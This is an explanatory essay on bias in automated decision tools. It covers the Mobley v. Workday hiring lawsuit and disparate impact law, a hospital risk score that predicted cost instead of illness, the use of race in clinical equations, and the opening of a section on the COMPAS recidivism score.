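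In July 2024 Lin rejected that argument, because employment agencies find candidates for employers and Mobley had found the vacancies himself. But she accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of employers. The main federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand it a job they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

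The ruling does not make every software company an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not responsible, because its product plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Lin also described a gap in the law that her reading closes. A vendor could build a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and sell it to employers who don't know it does this. Those employers would not have intended to discriminate, so unless the vendor were liable, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

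Lin was deciding only whether the complaint described a plausible case, so she had to accept its factual allegations as true. She found it plausible that the software caused the rejections, given their number, their timing and the research Mobley cited on biased algorithms, including Amazon's abandoned tool. She allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool harms a group is not the same as intending the harm.

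A hundred rejections are weak statistical evidence of discrimination, though they are enough to start a lawsuit. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340, reports the plaintiffs' claim that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. If the chance were one in 50, about one in eight would be. More importantly, one man's record doesn't show how applicants of another race or age fared.

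The agent theory also has a weak point. Under the common law, an agent acts subject to the control of the person it serves, but an employer can't see a vendor's decision rules or supervise them as they run. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) replies that the employer only needs the right to control the work, even if it rarely uses it. Customers can override a recommendation, reconfigure or switch off a feature, audit the results or end the contract. Workday's main defence, that customers control the software, may therefore help the plaintiffs argue that Workday is the customers' agent, though it also makes it harder to show that Workday took part in the decisions.

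### Whether the age law protects applicants

The age claim has advanced furthest. On 16 May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified it as a nationwide collective action under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over. People must choose to join a collective action, unlike a typical class action for damages, which includes everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out.

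The standard at this stage is low. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that Mobley had to describe a unified policy, and that Lin accepted the use of Workday's AI recommendations as one. She thought both sides could use evidence common to the group to address the main question, whether the system disadvantages applicants over 40, even though employers gave the recommendations different weight. Workday objected that the collective might contain hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". In July 2025 she added to the collective applicants screened by features from HiredScore, which Workday had acquired in 2024.

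Seyfarth Shaw, which reports on such cases for employers, criticised the certification for giving more weight to the plaintiffs' claims about what the products do than to Workday's evidence. The decision mostly refers to an "AI recommendation system" without defining it, although several different tools are involved. That vagueness mattered little when the only issue was whether to notify people, but it matters much more now that Workday is asking whether they belong in one case.

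In January 2026 Workday argued that the age law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. The relevant clause forbids an employer to classify "his employees" in a way that would deprive "any individual" of opportunities "or otherwise adversely affect his status as an employee". Whether it covers applicants depends on whether "any individual" is read broadly or as limited by the references to employees. Congress added applicants to the matching clause on race and sex in 1972 but not to the one in the age law. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have ruled that the clause excludes applicants.

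On 6 March 2026 Lin ruled that the law covers applicants. HR Dive (2026) reports that Workday pointed to Congress's failed attempts to amend the law, and that Lin replied that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments. Workday also relied on *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Lin held that the earlier California decision she was following did not depend on such deference. She added that a judge may still find an agency's reading persuasive, and that the EEOC's longstanding view that the law covers applicants persuaded her.

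Workday then asked Lin to let it appeal the question immediately to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers. She refused, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running list of reports on the case. The Ninth Circuit could still side with the other two appeals courts later, so the plaintiffs might win on the facts after years of work and then lose the federal age claim because of how the court reads one clause.

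### California law and the dispute over who may sue together

The March ruling also dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them. On 22 June 2026 Lin let the rewritten claims proceed. Workday had argued that California law did not cover people outside the state who applied for jobs outside it. Adam Brown explains on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, that the plaintiffs had by then alleged that Workday designed, trained and ran the screening tools from its California headquarters. Lin found that sufficient at this stage, and held that an agent can be directly liable under California law for its own discriminatory conduct.

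The disability claim comes from a cancer survivor with asthma. The plaintiffs say that Workday's tools can use employment gaps, like the one in the earlier example, and signs of medical leave as proxies for illness. Lin has not decided whether the tools do this. Workday objected only that the plaintiff had no permission to add the theory, and did not argue that the allegations were insufficient. Lin dismissed a separate claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it properly, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported.

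On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions as well. Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One opposes the classes, which would cover race, sex, age and disability. Workday says they would "sweep in millions of applicants" at hundreds of employers. The other filing asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. If she agrees, they would have to sue individually. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

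Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The case concerns three features: Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built them from different data and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000.

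The pymetrics results give this argument some support, because clear gaps appeared at only some positions. If Workday's features work similarly, a nationwide class would include many people who applied for jobs where the software produced no gap. The plaintiffs could best respond with evidence that a component all customers use lowers the scores of a protected group.

Another of Workday's arguments is less convincing. The company says that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applications to any employer fail, so the plaintiffs could report the same outcomes from both groups even if the features put older people at a disadvantage. A useful comparison would show whether the gap in success rates between older and younger applicants was wider at employers that used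 the features. The plaintiffs do not have that comparison either. According to Workday, their expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

Workday also told HR Dive that its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". This is a good answer to a claim of intentional discrimination, but a model that ignores these characteristics can still produce a large gap between groups. The company's statement to Claims Journal that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups is more relevant to unintended discrimination. But Law360 reported in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the company does not have to hand it over. As a result, neither the plaintiffs nor the public can check the results.

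### The disparate impact test applied to a screening model

If the case reaches trial, the court will judge the race and sex claims by the three-stage test in Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

| Question | Who must prove it | Main evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a particular practice cause a significant gap? | Applicants | Each applicant's group, score and outcome | Employer and vendor |
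| Is the practice related to the job and necessary for the business? | Employer, or vendor sued as its agent | A comparison of scores with later performance | Employer for performance, vendor for scores |
| Would another practice serve as well with a smaller gap, and did the employer refuse to use it? | Applicants | Tests of other models on the same people | Mostly the vendor |

Suppose a vendor's model screens applicants for a customer service job and recommends 400 of 1,000 White applicants and 130 of 500 Black applicants. The selection rates are 40% and 26%, an impact ratio of 0.65. The difference is more than five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

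The applicants must also tie the gap to a specific practice. If the model only gives scores and recruiters reject people, the recruiters may have caused some or all of the gap. Records of each applicant's score and whether a recruiter opened the application would help show how much each contributed. The applicants don't have to explain how the model works, because the statute lets them treat a decision process as one practice if they can't separate its parts. Hiring more Black applicants at a later stage is not a defense for the employer, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse an earlier discriminatory step.

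Missing age data can make a gap in selection rates look smaller. Suppose an employer selects 40% of younger applicants and 30% of an equal number of older ones, a ratio of 0.75. An expert who has to estimate age from graduation dates, and misclassifies 10% of each group, would find rates of 39% and 31%. The ratio would rise to about 0.79 even though the decisions were the same.

Once the applicants have proved a gap, the employer must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The usual evidence is a validation study, which checks whether people with higher scores later do the job better. Such a study needs more hires than many employers have. With only 50 hires, a correlation of 0.2 between score and performance could easily be due to chance. A vendor can combine data from many clients, but then it must show that their jobs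 are similar. As with the career gap, performance ratings from the managers who supplied the model's labels would prove little.

Suppose the employer passes this stage. The applicants' expert then retrains the model without employment gaps and finds that it would recommend 370 White and 160 Black applicants. The total is still 530, but the impact ratio rises to 0.86 and the correlation with performance falls from 0.30 to 0.29. Title VII doesn't specify how much accuracy an employer must give up, so the court would have to decide whether a loss of 0.01 matters. Upstart and its monitor had the same disagreement, but here the applicants can argue the point only if the vendor gives their expert the model and its training data.

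The age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined, is easier to defend against. Under *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), an employer can defend a practice that disadvantages older people by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, and it does not have to use the least harmful option. The age claim therefore lacks the third stage, which is the one best suited to software.

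### Why some technical remedies may be unlawful

Federal law forbids the simplest remedy in the example, which would be to lower the cut-off for Black applicants until the ratio reached 0.8. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores or using "different cutoff scores" on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to the US Employment Service, which had ranked each test-taker only against others of the same racial or ethnic group before referring people to employers, so two people with the same answers could receive different results.

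It is less clear whether a model that scores résumés counts as an "employment related test", but a developer who assumes it doesn't is taking a risk. The ban does not mention age or disability. The Supreme Court also held in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) that the federal age law does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones, so adjustments for age face fewer federal obstacles.

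Of the remedies described earlier, the pymetrics method seems the safest under the ban, because the company used race and sex only to choose between models, and every applicant then faced the same model and cut-off. Pope and Sydnor's method uses each person's group in training but then enters the same group value for everyone when scoring. Its defenders can say that nobody's score depends on their own race, though a court might object to using race in training. Karvonen and Marks's edit is harder to classify because it applies the same formula to everyone but changes the model's representation of each résumé by an amount that depends on how strongly the résumé signals race.

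The timing of a change to a selection process also affects whether it is legal. In 2003 the city of New Haven tested firefighters for promotion. In the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 White candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, a pass-rate ratio of 0.54. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit, and the firefighters who would have been promoted sued instead. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for them, holding that an employer may not discard results because of race unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that employers may consider how to design a test fairly for everyone before giving it. A developer who compares models before anyone applies is therefore in a much stronger position than an employer who changes models after seeing who passed.

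### Searching for the model with the smallest gap

Since developers can often choose among about equally accurate models, the law could require them to look for the one with the smallest gap between groups. The argument for this duty is strong when the search takes little effort. A company that can train 50 models in an afternoon and picks one without checking their gaps may disadvantage some applicants without benefiting anyone. Applicants can't easily do the search themselves, because they would first have to sue and then obtain the data.

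Under the statute, an employer is liable if applicants demonstrate an alternative and the employer "refuses to adopt" it. Read narrowly, this creates no duty to search for alternatives, because an employer cannot refuse an option it has never seen. A broader reading would count deliberately avoiding the search as a refusal. Fagan's proposal to give plaintiffs the data to search for alternatives themselves falls between these two readings.

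A deeper objection is that choosing a model for its racial results is itself a decision based on race. In the customer service example, the retrained model recommends 30 fewer White applicants. Those applicants might argue that they would have been recommended if the developer had not been trying to help another group. The developer can reply that nobody had a right to the first model, especially if it was no more accurate, and that both models treat applicants by the same rules whatever their race. *Ricci* gives this reply some support when the developer chooses the model before anyone applies. The reply is weaker when the developer knowingly gives up useful accuracy to reach a racial target.

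Searching among many models can also make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose 20 models all have a true impact ratio of 0.76, from selection rates of 50% and 38%, and the developer tests each on a separate sample of 400 people per group. By luck alone, the best of the 20 would on average appear to have a ratio of about 0.87. The developer would choose that model, report a success and later find that the gap remained. Larger test groups reduce this problem, and a second test of the chosen model on new people would reveal it. A search can also shrink the gap for one group while widening it for another, so the developer needs to check every group.

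These objections justify setting conditions on a search rather than abandoning it. The most defensible search is done before release, uses the same model and cut-off for everyone, sets the acceptable loss of accuracy in advance and confirms the result on new data.

### Where the rules stand

The federal government has largely stopped supporting disparate impact claims. The EEOC removed its AI hiring guidance from its website in January 2025. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion and the EEOC's December vote to rescind its hiring guidelines further reduced federal support. Those guidelines contained the four-fifths rule for detecting a gap in selection rates and described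 how to carry out a validation study to defend a test, so employers have lost the main federal standards for both.

Chang points out that the text of Title VII, including the words "any agent", is unchanged, and that Mobley's theory rests on that text and on common law rather than on EEOC guidance. Private plaintiffs can still sue. The practical loss may also be smaller than it looks. According to Seyfarth Shaw, the EEOC had never started its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, even before the executive order. The agency did file a brief supporting Mobley, and a future plaintiff is unlikely to get that support.

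Some states have taken the opposite approach. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) summarises several of their laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Since October 2026, an employer in Connecticut cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying that an automated tool was involved. The state's human rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account, but testing does not guarantee protection.

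HR Dive reported in March 2026 that, from the end of June, Colorado's AI Act would require employers to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. On 14 May, before that requirement took effect, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to notify candidates and obtain an independent bias audit every year. The audit reports impact ratios by race and sex, but the law sets no minimum ratio. It also does not require figures for age or disability, two of the grounds for Mobley's claims, so a tool could have a complete audit and still disadvantage older or disabled applicants.

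In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective" over the previous two years, according to Mills. The city had misrouted complaints and reviewed published audits only superficially. It has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a large employer could owe a substantial sum, but only if the city investigates.

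The European Union's AI Act puts more of the work on developers and requires them to do it before anyone complains. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers will have to examine their training data for bias, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to assign competent people to that oversight and tell applicants that the system is in use. The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act also permits developers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, which addresses the problem of missing group data. It sets no maximum gap between groups, and existing European laws on indirect discrimination continue to apply.

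### The case for and against disparate impact liability

Supporters of disparate impact liability can point to *Mobley*, where Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims early because nothing suggested that Workday wanted its software to disadvantage anyone. Without disparate impact, the federal case would have ended there, whatever the software did. A law that banned only intentional discrimination would rarely reach automated decisions, and it might give developers a reason not to check how their models affect different groups.

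Opponents of disparate impact law object that it makes employers answer for differences they did not cause. If schools or earlier employers gave one group fewer chances to gain a skill, a fair test of that skill will still show a gap. An employer that can't afford a validation study may find it cheaper to select each group at the same rate. The EEOC's chair has warned about this pressure towards quotas. In *Ricci*, Justice Antonin Scalia objected that the Constitution limits the government's power to treat people differently by race, yet disparate impact law pushes employers to treat them differently.

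The worry about quotas is serious, although an employer can defend its practice as necessary instead of using quotas, and hiring by quota would itself be disparate treatment. But small employers lack the data and expertise to prove a test valid.

This is a good reason to make vendors share the responsibility. A vendor has data from many clients, can retrain its model and can compare alternatives at much lower cost than any one customer could. Liability will encourage vendors to run those tests but may not lead them to disclose the results, because companies can ask their lawyers to direct the testing and then claim privilege. A rule requiring vendors to disclose impact ratios for each job would give applicants evidence they now struggle to get.

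## The hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

American health systems run care management programmes that offer patients with complicated health problems help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The staff are expensive, so places are limited, and health systems use software to find the patients likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

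Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these scores in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial product works, but this team had the score's inputs, the outcome it was trained to predict, its results, and records of the patients' later health.

### How the score chose patients

The software used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not receive the patient's race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

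Spending was a convenient label because, as Obermeyer said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, it summarises someone's health needs efficiently, is available in many data sets and needs no cleaning. It was also reasonable, because sicker people usually cost more to treat and the programme was partly meant to save money.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

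The sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured and in primary care at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Next year's spending at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
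| Next year's spending in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups, but at the cut-off for the programme Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs showed that, at equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia. Using results from earlier studies, Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

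The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, which explains both findings. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Earlier research suggests reasons including difficulty travelling to appointments or taking time off work, lower trust in the health system and biased treatment by doctors. The study did not separate the effects of these factors.

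To estimate how many Black patients the score was excluding, the researchers simulated a score without the gap. They replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illness, which a real score has to predict, so 46.5% is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast for a repaired score.

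### Two patients with the same illnesses

An invented example shows how the gap arises. Ruth and Joan have the same four chronic conditions. Ruth lives near her clinic and gets all the care her doctors recommend, which costs $2,500 per condition, or $10,000 a year. Joan gets less care because she can't easily leave work for appointments, and hers costs $2,000 per condition, or $8,000 a year.

Suppose the model predicts that each patient will spend as much next year as last year. Ruth scores $10,000 and Joan scores $8,000. If the cut-off is $9,000, only Ruth gets a place, although Joan is just as ill and probably needs the help more. If nothing changes in their lives, both predictions will be exactly right.

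Joan would need a fifth condition to reach Ruth's score. Among people who score $10,000, those with Ruth's access to care have four conditions and those with Joan's have five. If poor access is more common among Black patients, they will be sicker on average than other patients with this score. This can happen even if race isn't an input to the model, because past spending acts as a proxy for it.

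### Why the usual checks missed it

Whether a score is calibrated by group depends on the outcome it is checked against. If R is the score, C is next year's cost and H is next year's illness, the study found that

$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx E[C \mid R, \text{White}], \quad \text{but} \quad E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > E[H \mid R, \text{White}].$$

The score was therefore calibrated for cost, the label it was trained to predict, but not for patients' health needs. A developer would normally check a score only against its label, and the industry did the same. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

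Comparing selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the programme's cut-off, so the score selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of White patients. Under the four-fifths rule, White patients would have looked like the disadvantaged group, with an impact ratio of about 0.63. But Black patients were also sicker, with an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions compared with 1.20 for White patients, and their selection rate was not high enough to reflect this.

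A more accurate cost model would not necessarily have helped. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* describes a model that predicts the costs of patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, much better than the existing formula. The new model put 15.8% of Black patients in the lowest tenth of predicted costs, which closely matched their actual spending, while the old formula put 10.1% there. Medicare uses such predictions to set payments, but if a hospital used them to find patients who need more care, the new model could leave out more Black patients.

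### Repairing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way on the same patients, but with different labels. All three excluded race. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
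| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that mainly wants to save money. But if the aim is to help the sickest patients, the change improved both accuracy and fairness.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than its White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the same inputs and training process but trained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

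This remedy doesn't require race as an input or a separate cut-off for each group, so it avoids some of the legal problems with adjusting scores in hiring. The 84% figure makes the remedy look somewhat better than it is, though, because the new label included health and the test measured health. The figure also covers only which patients the score would select, not whether their health would improve.

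Developers who can't get a better label may still be able to choose better inputs. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used synthetic data based on the original patients to train two models to predict cost. One model used everything available, including past spending and demographics, while the other used only current health. At every programme size, the model with fewer inputs found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases and also enrolled more Black patients.

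Ruth and Joan show why. They both have four conditions, and once the model includes that number, their past spending adds no information about how ill they are and reflects only their access to care. If half of all patients are like Ruth and half are like Joan, a model that uses only the number of conditions predicts $9,000 for both women. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed a more general result for models in which an input has a simple linear effect. Dropping that input improves predictions of the true outcome if, given the other inputs, it is related to the label in one direction and to the true outcome in the opposite direction or not at all. A developer without data on the true outcome has to guess how the input is related to it.

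### What happened to the score

The study did not name the product. In a statement for a Senate hearing on AI in health care, Finance Committee chair Wyden (2024) identified the developer as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. In October 2019, two New York regulators had told UnitedHealth to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it. Government Technology reported that the company replied that the cost model was highly predictive of cost. This was true, but it did not address the criticism that the score predicted cost instead of illness.

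Optum also called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. It said the cost model was only one of many pieces of information used to select patients, and the most important was the doctor's expertise. The researchers had tested how much doctors corrected the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. If those with the worst predicted health had been chosen instead, it would have been 26.9%. As in the hiring experiment with biased recommendations, human review did little to correct the software.

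It is unclear whether the repair reached patients. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues, who were working with the company without pay, said the goal was to include it in a future version of the product. In February 2024, Obermeyer told the Senate hearing that it was unclear whether the algorithm was still on the market, according to KFF Health News' *The Health 202*.

Drawing on failures like this one, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* from Chicago Booth's Center for Applied AI recommends starting an audit by defining the problem the algorithm is meant to solve. Comparing possible labels may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available in the data on the cost score, were enough for its method to identify the least biased label.

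### Later audits and other labels

Some health systems now predict hospital use instead of cost. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) audited a model at UC Davis Health in California that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned hospital stay or an emergency visit in the next 12 months. They studied 114,311 patients and found that the model overestimated everyone's risk, because its training data contained equal numbers of patients with and without these events. But it overestimated the risk of a hospital stay by less for Black and Hispanic patients than for White patients. A Black patient was therefore somewhat more likely to be hospitalized than a White patient with the same score.

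By another measure in the same audit, the model did better for Black patients. At the cut-off for contacting patients, it missed 49% of Black patients who later had an unplanned hospital stay, compared with 61% of White patients and 70% of Asian American and Pacific Islander patients. Black patients had hospital stays at about twice the rate of White patients, so more of them scored above the cut-off even though their scores were slightly too low relative to those of White patients. Gupta and colleagues kept the cut-off, partly because of staff capacity.

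By contrast, the Hilltop Institute's *Evaluating a Predictive Model of Avoidable Hospital Events* (2024) found no meaningful bias by race or sex in a model that scores Medicare patients in Maryland. However, the institute created and runs the model, as its *Hilltop researchers publish study on predictive model bias* explains, so an independent audit would be stronger evidence.

Hospital use is probably a better measure of illness than total spending, but it also depends on access to care. People who rarely see a doctor may need emergency care more often, and people who fear the bill may stay away even when seriously ill. The UC Davis audit compared the model's predictions with actual hospital use, so it could not reveal people who needed care but never received it.

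Recorded diagnoses have a similar weakness, because a doctor has to find an illness before recording it. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, studied 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that tested everyone's blood when they joined. Of the participants whose results were in the disease range for diabetes, 19% had no record of the condition. The figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia.

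The researchers trained one set of models on recorded diagnoses and another on the blood results, then used each to choose 10% of the people without a diagnosis for testing. The models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with results in the disease range. The difference was especially large for diabetes in non-white participants, where training on blood results instead raised the share of unrecorded cases found from 32% to 89%.

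This gain came with many false positives. The diabetes model trained on blood results selected 74% of non-white participants without a diagnosis for testing, and only about 3% of those selected had a result in the diabetes range. The blood test may also give higher results for some South Asian and Black people than for others with the same blood sugar. Medical records can miss more illness in white people than in minority groups. Doctors had recorded anaemia in 57% of non-white participants who had signs of it, compared with 36% of white participants. Developers therefore can't assume which group a diagnosis label will disadvantage, and need to test the label against direct measurements.

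### Race in the kidney-function equation

The cost score left out race and still disadvantaged Black patients. Other clinical scores have included race deliberately, and doctors and researchers disagree about whether they should. The best-known example is the equation for estimating how fast the kidneys filter blood. Measuring this rate directly is difficult, so doctors estimate it from the patient's age, sex, and blood level of creatinine, a waste product.

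Older equations also used race. They gave a Black patient a higher estimate than a White patient with the same other values, and a higher estimate means healthier kidneys. If the adjustment adds 15%, a blood test that gives a White patient an estimate of 54 would give an otherwise identical Black patient 62. An estimate below 60 is a sign of chronic kidney disease, so only the White patient's result would suggest it.

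Critics say this adjustment denied Black patients care. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026), a brief from a health policy research organisation, states that separate estimates kept many Black patients from receiving a kidney transplant. It also cites research which found that removing race from a lung-function test would let more Black people qualify for a lung disease diagnosis and disability payments.

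Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) defend the accuracy of the older kidney equations in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*. Developers had included race because, without it, the equations usually underestimated Black patients' kidney function. Many hospitals responded to the criticism by giving everyone the estimate for White patients, which made Black patients look sicker than they probably were. This slightly increased diagnoses of chronic kidney disease among Black adults, and Coots and colleagues warn that some may have received inappropriate diagnoses or unnecessary treatment.

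These positions conflict less than they seem to. An equation can be accurate on average and still delay care for a Black patient whose kidneys are worse than the average adjustment implies. Removing race from the equation helps that patient but gives a misleadingly low estimate of kidney function for a Black patient whose kidneys are healthy. Transplants raise the separate question of how to share scarce kidneys. In 2021 the average wait for a kidney from a deceased donor was five years, so moving one patient forward makes someone else wait longer. Coots and colleagues argue that policymakers who want more equal access to transplants should change the allocation rules openly instead of using an inaccurate estimate. That seems right, because the same estimate also guides diagnosis and drug treatment.

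Better measurement has partly resolved the dispute. Researchers revised one of the main equations to use cystatin C, another substance in the blood, instead of race. Coots and colleagues report that the results are approximately calibrated for both groups. The revised equation is better than either older approach because it uses an additional measurement from the individual patient.

### When a race-blind score does harm

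Few other scores have such a good replacement for race. The economist Charles Manski and others have argued that a score should use race if doing so improves predictions, whatever the reason for the association. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) restates this view and says that critics have not explained why a predictor must be a cause of the disease. A race-blind score that underestimates one group's risk will fail to recommend some tests or treatments that would benefit people in that group.

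Coots and colleagues tested how much leaving out race affects diabetes screening, using survey data on about 18,000 Americans. They built two simple models from age and body mass index, and added race and ethnicity to one of them. The model without race underestimated risk for Asian people and overestimated it for White people, so it would not have recommended a blood test for some high-risk Asian people. But the two models gave the same recommendation for 94% of people. Most of the others were close to the cut-off, where the benefits of testing barely exceed the costs, so including race increased the total estimated benefit of screening by only 0.2%. The calculation assumed that every test had the same cost and every detected case the same benefit, but it shows that a large difference in calibration can have a small effect on patients.

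One objection to using race in clinical tools is its effect on doctors. *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, who warned in 2020 that clinicians who put race into their tools may treat disparities as "immutable facts rather than as injustices that require intervention". One example is a calculator for women considering a vaginal birth after a caesarean, which gave Black and Hispanic women a lower chance of success than White women. KFF describes these predictions as incorrect and says they led doctors to perform more caesareans on Black and Hispanic women. Coots and colleagues note that the predictions matched lower success rates found in other studies, but that race may have stood in for income, education or access to care. A later version without race had similar overall accuracy, although its developers did not report accuracy for each group.

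An association with race may also fail to hold in another hospital. One score for heart failure patients predicts a lower risk of dying in hospital for Black patients, because Black patients in the data used to build it died less often. Coots and colleagues suggest that those patients may have had unusually good access to heart specialists. If so, a hospital serving poorer patients that used the score could underestimate its Black patients' risk of dying.

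The value of including race therefore depends on the label as well as on where a hospital uses the score. The diabetes label combined blood tests with earlier diagnoses, so race helped correct errors in predicting the disease. With a cost label, including race can add errors in predicting illness. The model that used only the number of conditions gave Ruth and Joan the same score. If it also included race, and race closely tracked access to care, it would again predict about $10,000 for Ruth and $8,000 for Joan. Its cost predictions would be more accurate, but Joan would lose her place.

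## The COMPAS risk score and the conflict between fairness measures

The hospital score passed its developer's fairness check but was unfair by the measure that mattered to patients. People have argued longer about COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Even those who accept the same figures disagree about whether it is fair, because it passes one reasonable test of fairness and fails another.

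### How courts use the score

Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, most defendants in Broward County, Florida, answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they are booked into jail. The software then scores them from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, of violence and of missing a court date. Scores of 1 to 4 are low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

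Broward County mainly uses the scores to decide whether to release people before trial. Elsewhere, officials use risk scores to help decide bond amounts, parole and sometimes sentences. Officials justify these decisions on grounds of public safety, so a high score can help keep someone in jail who has not been convicted.

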